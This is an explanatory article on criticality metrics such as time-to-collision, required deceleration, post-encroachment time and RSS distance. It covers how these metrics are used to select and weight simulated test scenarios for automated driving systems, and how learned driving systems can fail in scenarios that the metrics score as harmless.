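# Criticality metrics for choosing driving test scenarios, and the failures of learned driving systems they can miss

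## Scenario-based testing and the idea of a criticality score

A criticality metric is a formula that scores how dangerous a traffic situation is if it continues. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users collide if both keep moving as they are. Another is required deceleration, the lowest constant deceleration that would avoid a collision. Traffic engineers began developing such measures around 1970 to study human drivers. Today, developers of automated driving systems (the hardware and software that drive a vehicle, with or without a person supervising) use them to decide which situations to test and how much weight to give each result.

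### Why driving more miles does not settle it

The obvious way to test a driving system is to drive it and count the crashes. The trouble is that the worst crashes are rare. Suppose a system has a fatal crash with probability F in any one mile, independently of the other miles. Its chance of covering n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million miles, the developer needs a clean run so long that a system with exactly that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

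(1 − 0.00000001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999999) ≈ 300 million miles.

A single fatal crash along the way pushes the requirement to about 474 million.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that a test would need 275 million failure-free miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which means driving 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. The human benchmark was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator.

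The argument applies far more to deaths than to lesser harms. Kalra and Paddock note that a few million miles without an injury, or without any crash, would be enough to demonstrate safety on those measures. A large operator can also now reach the total required for deaths, since Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But those miles included crashes, and Waymo accumulated them after its cars had gone into service, whereas a developer needs the answer beforehand. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same throughout, so a developer who replaces the software has to argue that the old miles still count.

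### Scenarios and simulated runs

Scenario-based testing leaves out most uneventful driving. It uses scenarios, which are descriptions of short stretches of traffic that specify the road, the road users and their movements. The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle. In one scenario, the ego vehicle follows a van at 50 km/h on a two-lane road, and the van brakes. A scene is a single instant of a scenario, including the position and speed of every road user.

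Most of the testing happens in simulation. The simulator computes the ego vehicle's sensor data or, in simpler set-ups, supplies a list of objects and their positions. The driving system returns steering and braking commands, the simulator moves every vehicle a fraction of a second ahead, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this closed-loop because the system's actions change what it meets next, so the same scenario can end in a smooth stop for one system and a collision for another. Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, give the usual reasons for using simulation: it is cheaper than physical testing, engineers can repeat and control it, and it can include rare situations that recorded datasets often lack.

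Testers still have to choose which scenarios to run. Varying five things in the braking van scenario, such as the two speeds, the gap, the braking force and the light, gives 100,000 versions if each can take ten values. With junctions, cyclists, roadworks and rain added, there are too many versions to run them all, even in simulation.

### Learned components and unfamiliar inputs

What a tester should look for depends on how the system can fail. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classic driving system as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor data into objects with positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning then works out a path for the ego vehicle, and a control layer converts that path into steering, throttle and braking.

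Engineers can write a component as rules or train it on data. To train it, they collect a large set of examples and use an algorithm to adjust the component's internal parameters until its outputs match those in the examples. For perception, an example might be a camera image with a box around each pedestrian. For planning, it might be a recorded situation together with what a human driver did in it. Engineers don't give the component a definition of a pedestrian, so it learns whatever patterns in the examples produce the right outputs, and these may differ from the ones a person would use.

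An end-to-end network takes this furthest by turning sensor data into steering and acceleration within a single network. Training adjusts the whole network together, so an error in the steering can change even the earliest stages of image processing. Separate modules pass each other results that an engineer can read, such as the tracked object list, which is the system's record of what is around it, but an end-to-end network need not produce such a list. Nebot and Berrio Perez see a turning point in version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which in 2024 replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. They report similar plans at Rivian and in a partnership between Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA.

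They argue that networks that learn from a large fleet's driving handle novel situations more robustly than earlier systems, because their training has covered many more situations. But they grant that a network trained to copy human drivers can struggle with rare cases, because its data contains few or none of them. Developers add a second stage of training, which rewards safe outcomes in edge cases that they have collected from the fleet or made up. Only experiments can show how well this training carries over to other edge cases.

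So a learned component can fail because an input is unusual to it, even when the situation looks easy to a person. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, build a definition on this. For them a new observation x with its correct label y is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the distribution of the training data. Danger does not appear in the formula. A child stepping out from behind a parked car is risky, but a system may have had thousands of examples of it, and then it is no corner case for perception. An unfamiliar animal standing well ahead on an empty road may be one. Their comparison with older classifications keeps the two properties apart: it has a "risky scenario", which occurred in training and still carries a potential for collision, and a "novel scenario", which did not occur in training and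 carries no increased potential. They also mention an older scheme that lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some commercial systems at the time operated only in traffic jams.

A component may cope well with something unfamiliar. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured how often that happens in the driving simulator CARLA, using 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one route has a single unfamiliar feature, such as the look of an obstacle. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the unfamiliar routes. One model, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, so a failure to detect objects cannot explain its errors. Its score at construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left only the large warning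 sign. The four best models did much better when the unfamiliar feature was something ahead that only required braking, with an average drop of 7.2% in a combined score.

The success rate of a rule-based program with the same access to simulator data fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. However, the researchers had extended the program to handle the new scenarios, which makes the comparison less informative than it looks. They also do not claim that the figures transfer to real roads. The pairs do isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because everything else stays the same.

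### From near misses to a number

The measures that testers now apply to such systems come from road safety research. Crashes at any one junction are so rare that an engineer may have to count them for several years before a pattern shows. Perkins and Harris (1968), working at General Motors, studied near misses instead. Their paper, *Traffic conflict characteristics*, defined more than twenty types of "traffic conflict", which an observer could recognise by an evasive action such as braking or swerving. To make detection objective, Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed measuring the time left until the two vehicles would collide. Hydén and Allen developed the approach further during the 1970s.

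The Swedish version of the technique classed a conflict as serious if TTC was under 1.5 seconds when a road user began to evade. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, report that its early use at an urban intersection gave on the order of one crash per 100,000 such conflicts. They also report that in studies from the 1980s, crashes sometimes rose with the number of conflicts, sometimes showed no relation to it, and sometimes fell. The road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer had suggested treating each conflict as an opportunity for a crash, so that the expected number of crashes is the number of conflicts times a crash-to-conflict ratio. This approach works only if the ratio is stable across places and kinds of driver.

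Davis and colleagues work out what the ratio consists of. Let u stand for the background conditions (speeds, distances, reaction time), x for the strength of the evasive action, and x_min(u) for the weakest action that still prevents a crash under those conditions. Then

P(crash) = Σ P(u) · P(x < x_min(u) | u),

with the sum running over all conditions u. P(u) is how often the conditions occur. The other term is the chance that the driver does less than they demand. Measures such as required deceleration grade a situation by x_min, by how much it demands. As a guide to human crashes this is reasonable, provided that people mostly fall short when a situation demands a lot of them. But the sum has no cut-off, and Davis and colleagues draw the consequence that crashes can come from any region of the conditions, each weighted by how drivers respond there. They had human drivers in mind. With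 a learned system at the wheel, the chance of doing too little may depend on what the obstacle looks like, which x_min does not measure at all. Their model also assumes that a stronger evasive action never causes a crash. A system that swerves around a harmless mailbox, as PlanT 2.0 did in one of the simulated routes, falls outside it.

Developers of automated vehicles adopted measures such as time to collision (TTC) and gave them a common form. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines a criticality metric as a function κ(S, t) that assigns a number to a traffic scene S at time t. It defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues, and stresses that most metrics capture only certain aspects of this risk. A metric for a whole scenario also accounts for changes over time, for example by taking the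 lowest TTC in the scenario. All the metrics reviewed treat road users as black boxes, with formulas that may include positions and speeds but not the workings of the ego vehicle's software. Westhofen and colleagues note that TTC and related metrics were designed to analyse human behaviour, and they urge great care in applying them to automated driving.

Testers use criticality scores for two main purposes. The first is to select scenarios, for instance by filtering a large set of recorded traffic for situations with dangerous scores. The second is to weight results, so that running a dangerous situation far more often than it occurs on the road does not distort the estimated crash rate.

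### Kinematically benign scenarios

A scenario is kinematically benign if it has a long TTC and a low required deceleration when it is scored for selection, regardless of what happens when a given system later drives it. This includes scenarios with no collision course, which have an infinite TTC. No universal threshold defines a "long" TTC. The Swedish 1.5 seconds is one choice among several, and Westhofen and colleagues note that a sensible limit can differ between human and automated driving.

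It matters when a scenario is scored, because TTC falls to zero in any run that ends in contact. If runs are scored afterwards, every collision looks critical and the metric can never be found to have missed one. Suppose an ego vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and a truck is standing across the road 100 metres ahead. TTC is 7.2 seconds and the required deceleration is just under 1 m/s², which is gentle braking. If a human driver brakes evenly and stops five metres short, TTC never falls below about 3 seconds, so a recording of the drive looks unremarkable. If a driving system does not register the truck and continues at constant speed, after six seconds TTC is 1.2 seconds and the required deceleration is nearly 6 m/s². Both values now indicate danger, but only because the system failed, and a tester who rejected the scenario because of its original score will never see them.

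Such a case is easy to invent, but it takes evidence to show whether learned driving systems fail in kinematically benign scenarios often enough, and with enough harm, that a test programme built on these scores would miss something important. The answer depends on exposure (how often the situation occurs in real driving) and severity (how much harm follows when the system gets it wrong). There is a serious argument that the answer is no. If the failures at low scores are mostly needless stops and scraped bumpers, a developer who can run only a limited number of tests is right to run few of them there.

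## What time-to-collision, required deceleration and similar measures calculate

Whether a scenario is rated benign depends on the formula. Westhofen and colleagues compare 43 criticality metrics, most of which build on a few simple calculations. One car following another on a straight road illustrates these calculations. Let v₁ be the ego vehicle's speed, v₂ the speed of the vehicle in front, and d the gap between their bumpers.

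### Time-to-collision and required deceleration

Time-to-collision divides the gap by the closing speed:

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂) if v₁ > v₂; otherwise TTC is infinite.

The closing speed is the ego vehicle's speed if the object ahead is stationary, and the sum of the two vehicles' speeds if the other vehicle is oncoming. TTC is the time until collision if nobody reacts. Drivers normally do react, so it is not really a forecast.

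Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, point out that time-to-collision is infinite when a car drives a few metres behind another on a motorway at exactly the same speed, even though light braking by the car in front could cause a crash.

The Swedish limit of 1.5 seconds is one of several TTC thresholds in use. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), the online catalogue that accompanies the review, also lists 1 second (Hayward's value), 1.22 seconds and 3 seconds. Gamerdinger and colleagues report values from 1 to 4 seconds. The metric is still in everyday use. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics* documents scenario-testing software whose TTC function assumes constant velocity and can return infinity. For *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) had language models write 300,000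 driving scenarios, ran them in simulation and computed safety measures such as the lowest TTC.

Required deceleration measures effort instead of time. A vehicle that sheds its closing speed at a constant rate b covers a relative distance of (v₁ − v₂)² / 2b while doing so. Setting this distance equal to the gap gives the limiting value, at which the vehicles only just fail to collide:

b_req = (v₁ − v₂)² / 2d.

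The formula assumes that the vehicle in front keeps a constant speed. If that vehicle is braking at a rate b₂, the ego vehicle's required deceleration increases by b₂, and this result is valid only while the vehicle in front is still moving. The formula also assumes that the ego vehicle starts braking immediately, so it ignores reaction time.

Westhofen's catalogue lists thresholds for required deceleration from different uses. One study used 3.4 m/s² to sort scenarios. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems use 5 m/s² in their requirement on emergency manoeuvres, and work on automatic emergency braking uses 6 m/s². Tyre grip limits deceleration to μ·g, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is 9.8 m/s². A dry road with a μ of 0.8 allows about 7.8 m/s², and a slippery road with a μ of 0.2 allows only about 2 m/s². The brake threat number is the required deceleration divided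 by the available deceleration. At a value of 1 or more, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision.

### Headway, post-encroachment time and the RSS distance

Time headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed, d / v₁, which gives the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where the vehicle in front is now. Headway does not depend on the front vehicle's speed, v₂, so it stays short when one car tailgates another at equal speed, the case TTC misses. Several countries use it in their traffic rules. According to Westhofen, Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, Sweden recommends 3 and fines below 1, and Austria recommends 2 and fines below 0.4.

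Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing traffic. It takes a patch of road that both vehicles pass over, the conflict area, and measures how long the patch stays empty between them:

PET = (time the later vehicle enters) − (time the earlier vehicle leaves).

PET is calculated from two recorded times, so it involves no prediction. The catalogue gives limits of 1 and 1.5 seconds for a critical encounter and classes anything above 2 seconds as normal. If both vehicles are in the conflict area at once, PET cannot be calculated. PET can also be high after a narrow escape. If a driver brakes to a halt just short of the conflict area, waits for a moment and then drives on, the PET may be several seconds.

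Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) started from a different question. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, working at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, wanted a mathematical version of the duty of care in tort law. A car boxed in by traffic cannot rule out being hit, they argue, but it can drive so that it never causes an accident. For a car following another, that means keeping a minimum distance:

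d_min = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b_min − v₂² / 2b_max,

or zero if the result is negative. The formula describes a bad case. The vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. For a response time ρ the ego vehicle does the worst thing possible and accelerates at a, and only then does it brake, at a moderate rate b_min. The first three terms add up the distance the ego vehicle covers before it stops, and the last subtracts the stopping distance of the vehicle in front. Similar formulas cover oncoming traffic and sideways distance. The metric that Westhofen and colleagues derive from RSS has only two values: a situation is dangerous if both the lengthwise and the sideways distance to some other road user are too small, and otherwise it is not.

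RSS needs no threshold, which Gamerdinger and colleagues count as an advantage, but someone must still choose values for its four parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave those values to discussion with regulators. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a b_max of 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 134 metres if b_min is 4 m/s² and 91 metres if it is 6 m/s².

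*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-assisted proof that RSS prevents collisions in the lengthwise direction. The proof applies to a model in which the car has the correct positions of the other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors separately, mainly by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. Westhofen and colleagues cite later work showing that RSS does not cover uncertainty in perception or some cases on slopes and changing road surfaces.

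### A pole and a motorway

Suppose a car is rolling towards a pole at 3.6 m/s, about 13 km/h. The table compares three moments of its approach with two motorway scenes. The RSS column uses the parameters above with a b_min of 4 m/s² and treats the pole as a stationary vehicle in front.

| Scene | TTC | Required deceleration | Headway | RSS minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 m/s, pole 15 m ahead | 4.2 s | 0.43 m/s² | – | 8.5 m |
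| 3.6 m/s, pole 5 m ahead | 1.4 s | 1.3 m/s² | – | 8.5 m |
| 3.6 m/s, pole 2 m ahead | 0.56 s | 3.2 m/s² | – | 8.5 m |
| 30 m/s, 30 m behind a car at 20 m/s | 3.0 s | 1.7 m/s² | 1.0 s | 134 m |
| 30 m/s, 5 m behind a car at 30 m/s | infinite | 0 | 0.17 s | 103 m |

TTC and required deceleration rank the pole at 5 metres and the motorway car closing at 10 m/s in opposite orders. The pole is more urgent by TTC, at 1.4 seconds against 3.0, but less urgent by required deceleration, at 1.3 m/s² against 1.7. A tester who selected scenes with a TTC below 1.5 seconds would keep the pole and drop the motorway car, while one who selected scenes requiring more than 1.5 m/s² would do the reverse.

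The reason is a simple relation between the two formulas:

b_req = (v₁ − v₂) / (2 · TTC).

At equal TTC, the scene with the higher closing speed requires harder braking. The motorway car has more than twice as much time as the car near the pole, but it has almost three times as much speed to lose, so it must brake harder. The two metrics therefore rank these scenes differently, and neither ranking is wrong, because TTC measures the time left and required deceleration measures the braking needed. Anyone who uses only one of them in a test programme has decided, perhaps without noticing, whether time or braking matters.

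At 15 metres, the pole looks harmless by every measure in the table. Its TTC is above 4 seconds, the highest threshold, and the car has almost twice the distance required under RSS. If the car continues at the same speed, TTC falls to 1.5 seconds at 5.4 metres and 1 second at 3.6 metres. Required deceleration does not reach 3.4 m/s² until the pole is 1.9 metres away, about half a second before contact.

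### The motion model inside a metric

On a straight road it is easy to say what "keeps its present motion" means. Elsewhere a metric needs an explicit motion model, which predicts where each road user will be after t seconds. Westhofen and colleagues therefore define TTC in two steps. The model predicts both paths, and TTC is the earliest time at which the predicted distance between the two road users is zero. The simplest model treats each road user as a point:

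position after t seconds = p + v·t + ½·a·t² + …

Stopping after the second term gives constant velocity, meaning a straight line at a steady speed. Other models let a vehicle turn at a steady rate or represent its wheels and steering.

Treating each car as a point with constant velocity works well for car-following, because both points move along the same line and a faster one behind must eventually reach the one ahead. At a junction the lines cross at a single spot, and the model predicts a collision only if both points reach that spot at the same instant. If two cars approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s, one 30 metres away and the other 31, they arrive after 3.0 and 3.1 seconds. The points never meet, so TTC is infinite, but real cars would crash. This is why Westhofen and colleagues find that TTC with a point model is infinite in many intersection scenes.

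Giving the cars a shape helps. If each is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, it occupies the shared square of road for 0.63 seconds, and the model predicts a collision whenever the arrival times differ by less than that. If they differ by 0.7 seconds, the second car enters the square 0.07 seconds after the first has left it. That gap is the PET, and it is an extremely close call, but TTC is still infinite throughout.

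A constant-velocity model also mispredicts turns. It extends the present heading as a straight line, so the predicted path of a car halfway through a left turn leads off the road. The prediction can change abruptly from one moment to the next. Westhofen and colleagues describe how, for a metric related to TTC, a small change in the other vehicle's heading can take the score from critical to infinite while the actual danger hardly changes.

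Better geometry can catch some of these cases. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) addresses sideswipes, in which vehicles touch along their sides. Conventional TTC misses these because it uses only lengthwise motion. An earlier two-dimensional version computes one time for lengthwise contact and one for sideways contact, checks that the vehicles would really overlap at that moment, and takes the smaller value. This earlier version assumes that both vehicles point the same way, which fails for an articulated lorry changing lanes. The new version accounts for the separate headings of the tractor and the trailer. In 30 simulated scenarios, it correctly identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, against 7 for the earlier version. The test was small and used scenarios of the kind the measure was designed for.

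### What combining metrics achieves

In their review, Westhofen and colleagues consider TTC a reliable indicator in car-following and suitable for filtering large sets of motorway recordings, though such a filter is unlikely to find every critical scenario. They advise against relying on it alone for urban intersections. The catalogue's entry on the metric, Criticality Metrics' *Time To Collision (TTC)*, rates TTC's sensitivity (the share of critical situations it flags) as only medium, because a critical scene may contain no predicted collision. The entry rates its specificity (the share of uncritical situations it does not flag) as high.

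Their main remedy is to use several metrics together, which they call imperative for adequate coverage even on motorways. They show how to choose a set using the example of an unprotected left turn, in which the ego vehicle has to cross the path of oncoming traffic. From all 43 metrics, they remove those that do not meet the task's requirements. They remove TTC early, along with seven others that need a predicted collision, and also remove metrics designed for car-following, such as headway. Fourteen remain, including PET, required acceleration, the brake threat number and three estimates of collision probability.

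The case for retaining required acceleration is uncertain, because the metric depends on the same motion predictions as TTC. The review defines it as the gentlest braking that keeps the predicted distance above zero. If the motion model predicts no contact, the required braking is zero, just as TTC is infinite. Westhofen's catalogue rates the metric's sensitivity as high on the ground that most critical situations between two road users produce a high value at some point. That may be true, but the calculated value is high only if the model predicts contact. According to the review, many such ratings rest on expert judgement because no measurements were available, and it calls for quantitative studies to confirm or refute them.

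Keeping every scenario that any one metric flags raises sensitivity but also produces more false alarms. Requiring two metrics to agree has the opposite effect. One combined metric in the review counts required acceleration only if |t₁² − t₂²| is below 3 s², where t₁ and t₂ are the times at which the two vehicles would reach the crossing point. Arrivals after 3.0 and 3.4 seconds meet this condition, but arrivals after 10.0 and 10.4 seconds do not. The condition sensibly excludes distant encounters, whose outcome is still open, but the combined metric can therefore be zero when required acceleration alone is not.

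Metrics that use the same inputs all miss whatever those inputs leave out. Westhofen and colleagues observe that most metrics measure physical symptoms, such as short distances and hard braking, which appear near the end of the causal chain leading to an accident. They suggest building new metrics from earlier causes, including environmental conditions and traffic rule violations.

### Six ways a dangerous scenario can get a low score

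The formulas alone show how a scenario that ends badly can look harmless when a tester scores it.

Engineers often compute metrics from the ego vehicle's own tracked object list, which may be missing an object. If the perception system has not detected the pole, TTC is infinite from 15 metres away until impact. The missed detection causes the crash and also keeps it from affecting the score, and no improvement to the formula helps. Westhofen and colleagues propose carrying measurement errors through the calculation as intervals, so that a gap of 4 to 6 metres and a speed of 3.2 to 4.0 m/s give a TTC between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds, but this cannot be done for an object that is not in the list. Using ground truth, a record of what was really there taken from a simulator or careful labelling, fixes the missing input. It only restores the proper score, though, which for the pole at 15 metres is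 still an unremarkable 4.2 seconds. Some researchers have instead built metrics around perception errors.

Sometimes the data include an object but the scoring program skips it. Many metrics compare pairs of road users, so a program may leave out anything static. Leaving out static objects also avoids some false alarms. A car going round a bend at 10 m/s briefly points straight at a lamp post 15 metres away, and a constant-velocity TTC of 1.5 seconds would flag this ordinary bend as critical. Programs can also miss thin or low objects. If the data describe a chain between two posts only as two posts, the predicted path runs between them. A program that ignores everything below a certain height, to avoid reacting to bumps in the road, may also ignore a low barrier. A better metric fixes most of these problems. The formula for a stationary object already exists, and a motion model that follows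 the bend would remove the false alarm at the lamp post. Detecting the chain also requires data that record it as an obstacle. Such data can be hard to find. Gamerdinger and colleagues, for example, had to leave one metric untested because no suitable dataset showed a car steering around a static obstacle.

The ego vehicle can also create the danger itself after the tester has scored the scenario, and neither better data nor a better metric can fully solve this problem before the test. Suppose two cars travel side by side at the same speed, 1.5 metres apart. TTC is infinite and required deceleration is zero. Then the ego vehicle swerves into the other lane for no good reason, much as PlanT 2.0 swerved around the mailbox in the Fail2Drive experiment. No data available beforehand could have included that swerve. Worst-case TTC does allow for it, because it considers every path that the two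 vehicles could physically take and returns the time to the earliest possible collision. Criticality Metrics recommends it for filtering data, with a threshold of 1 second. But if each car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², the two could touch after 0.6 seconds, and so could any two cars during a normal overtaking manoeuvre. Westhofen and colleagues dropped this metric from their left-turn example because it did not separate harmless passes from close encounters well enough. A metric could use the driving system's planned path instead of a straight line, but that plan exists only once the system is driving.

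Other dangers involve no conflict partner, the second road user or object with which a metric computes a possible collision. A car that drives into deep water or off the end of an unfinished road may have nothing near it, which makes every formula based on a gap undefined or infinite. A few metrics need only one vehicle, such as jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, but a car that rolls smoothly into a flooded underpass has almost no jerk. A more promising metric in the review estimates collision probability by simulating many possible paths and treats any path that leaves the drivable area as a collision. It needs up-to-date data on the drivable area, because a map that correctly marks the underpass as drivable on most days is wrong during a flood.

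These metrics also miss harm that happens after the first contact. At contact, TTC is zero and calculating required deceleration would involve dividing by zero. A metric that records whether an accident occurred switches from 0 to 1 and stays there. Even severity measures usually describe only the impact. Delta-v, for example, is a vehicle's change in speed during the collision. None of these formulas accounts for whether the vehicle then stops, pulls over or drives on, although that can decide how badly someone is hurt. More accurate positions and speeds up to the moment of contact would make no difference. Testers would need a separate metric for behaviour after contact, and a simulator that keeps running and models the contact realistically. That could improve how they judge a run, but it would not help them choose the scenario in advance, since the danger appears only if the first collision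 happens.

Finally, low speed by itself makes a situation score as less critical. Halving the speed towards a fixed object doubles TTC and cuts required deceleration to a quarter. The effect is even stronger in metrics that include severity. Gamerdinger and colleagues describe one such index, v₁² / TTC, with a threshold of 100. The motorway car closing at 10 m/s scores 300, while the car 2 metres from the pole scores 23 and would reach 100 only at 47 centimetres, an eighth of a second before impact.

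This is partly appropriate, because slow impacts usually do less harm. Westhofen and colleagues quote a model in which the probability that a two-vehicle collision is fatal is about (Δv / 31.74)⁴, with delta-v in metres per second. A delta-v of 10 m/s gives roughly 1 in 100, and 3.6 m/s gives 1 in 6,000. Better data on position and speed would not change such scores, and they need no correction if the only damage is a bent bumper. But the model describes collisions between vehicles, and a child in front of a car moving at 3.6 m/s produces the same TTC and required deceleration as the pole. A better metric would need the type of object as an input, as well as its position and speed.

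## How scores select and weight tests

A developer with a million recorded scenarios and time to run only ten thousand needs a rule for choosing among them. The developer can use criticality scores as a cut-off or base a sampling plan on them. Both methods can go wrong, in different ways, when a driving system fails in kinematically benign scenarios.

### Keeping the scenarios past a threshold

To apply a threshold, a program replays each recorded scenario, computes the metric at every instant and keeps the worst value, such as the lowest TTC. It discards the scenarios whose worst value is on the safe side of the threshold. The driving system under test then drives the remaining scenarios in simulation, and the tester counts the failures.

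That count covers only the scenarios that survived the filter. The failure rate over all driving is

P(failure) = P(kept) · P(failure | kept) + P(discarded) · P(failure | discarded).

Testers can calculate the share of scenarios kept from the recordings, and they can measure how often the system fails in those scenarios by running the tests. No test measures how often it fails in the discarded scenarios. A tester who multiplies the kept share by its failure rate and reports the result as the overall failure rate has assumed that the system never fails in the discarded scenarios.

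Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, turned this assumption into a formal condition. Their score for a scenario x is

V(x) = P(x) · P(S | x),

where P(x) is how often the scenario occurs on the road and P(S | x) is the probability that a stand-in model of the vehicle crashes in it. Scenarios with V above a threshold form the test library. Unlike TTC, this score takes account of frequency. A meteor hitting a car is extremely dangerous, they note, but far too rare to be a useful test. They prove that testing only the library gives the correct crash rate on average if the tested vehicle never crashes outside it. They also warn that real vehicles may not meet this condition, and they recommend running a small share of the tests outside the library.

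Some of the same researchers later described a competency test modelled on the human driving test (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). For cut-ins, in which another car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, they sort the cases by required deceleration into five levels: trivial, low, medium, high and infeasible. They set the risk of trivial cases to zero and run none of them. A pass in one case also counts as evidence for similar cases, but the harder the case, the smaller the range of similar cases it covers.

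Liu and colleagues test the decisions a vehicle makes when its hardware and software work as intended, and a vehicle that has correctly detected a distant cut-in has almost nothing left to do. But they also write that end-to-end models can fail during routine driving. A system that sometimes fails to detect a distant car could pass every cut-in case in this test.

A cut-off rests on the assumption that a system which copes with hard cases will also cope with easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in simulation in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. The ego vehicle had to cross or join the path of an approaching vehicle that had priority, with a stationary vehicle further along the ego vehicle's route. Placing either of the other vehicles farther away makes the case strictly easier, because every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe. They ran eight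 openly available driving systems through four kinds of scenario. All four end-to-end systems failed some easier cases after passing a harder one. Each did so in one or two kinds of scenario, in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases of those kinds. Apollo was the only one of the four modular systems to do the same, in 3.9% of its lane-change cases.

Far more failures occurred at the boundary where going first had only just become possible. Transfuser, an end-to-end system, failed this way in 71.5% of its cases at intersections with yield signs. A tester who can run only a few tests should therefore start with the hard cases, although passing them does not show that a system will pass the easier ones. Even the easier cases involved an approaching vehicle with priority, so the experiment did not measure how often systems fail when no response is needed.

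Li and colleagues mainly object that test methods fail to balance criticality against normal operating conditions, meaning a working vehicle on a properly marked road among people who obey the rules. Many methods make scenarios more dangerous without checking that the ego vehicle has a safe way to respond. In one analysis they cite, other vehicles were to blame for 151 of the 192 accidents that the tool AV-Fuzzer generated. Methods that respect normal conditions tend to produce cases too easy to reveal much. For example, suppose two vehicles approach a merge at the same speed, and the conflict zone extends 5 metres either side of the merge point. If one is more than 10 metres further from the merge point than the other, they cannot collide, even if the ego vehicle ignores the other one.

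Li and colleagues want tests that the ego vehicle will fail unless it changes speed. This requirement is a sound way to test reactions, but it excludes every test in which the vehicle should carry on, and those are the tests that would reveal a needless swerve or stop.

### Sampling high scores more often and correcting for it

In importance sampling, the tester still runs low-scoring scenarios, but less often than they occur on the road, and runs high-scoring ones more often. The tester then multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the changed frequencies. If cut-ins make up 2% of driving but 40% of the tests, each crash in a cut-in counts as one twentieth of a crash.

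Let P(x) be the probability of meeting scenario x on the road and q(x) the probability of choosing it for a test. The estimator in Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, amounts to

estimated crash rate = (1/n) · Σ W(xᵢ) · I(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x).

Here n is the number of tests, the tester draws each xᵢ from q, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. On average, a scenario contributes q(x) · W(x) · P(crash | x). The q cancels, which leaves the scenario's true share of the crash rate, P(x) · P(crash | x). This works only if q(x) is above zero for every scenario in which a crash can happen on the road. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning it would be correct on average if the tester repeated the whole programme many times. A hard threshold sets q to zero for every scenario that scores below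 it, which breaks the condition if the system can crash in any of those scenarios.

A developer runs the programme once, so the spread of the estimate matters as well. Its variance is

(1/n) · [ Σ P(x)² · P(crash | x) / q(x) − P(crash)² ].

Dividing by q(x) can make the estimate unreliable. If a common scenario occasionally leads to a crash but the tester rarely chooses it, any crash in that scenario gets a very large weight. Most runs of the programme will then contain no such crash and give an estimate that is too low, while a few will contain one and give an estimate that is far too high.

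*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a standard precaution, which is to build q as a mixture that covers every separate region of dangerous scenarios. This helps only with regions the tester already knows about.

### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, critical scenarios make up 1% of driving, and the system fails in 1 of every 1,000 of them. Benign scenarios make up the other 99%, and the system fails in 2 of every 100,000 of them. The tester can run 100,000 tests.

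| | Critical | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving | 1% | 99% |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Failures per million scenarios on the road | 10 | 19.8 |
| Tests in a plan that favours critical scenarios | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures that this plan finds on average | 99 | 0.02 |
| Tests in the plan with the least variance | 6,700 | 93,300 |
| Failures that this plan finds on average | 6.7 | 1.9 |

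A critical scenario is 50 times as likely to produce a failure as a benign one, but benign scenarios account for about two thirds of all failures because they are much more common. The true rate is 29.8 failures per million scenarios. A tester who runs only critical scenarios, and correctly adjusts for how rare they are, reports 10 per million, about a third of the true rate.

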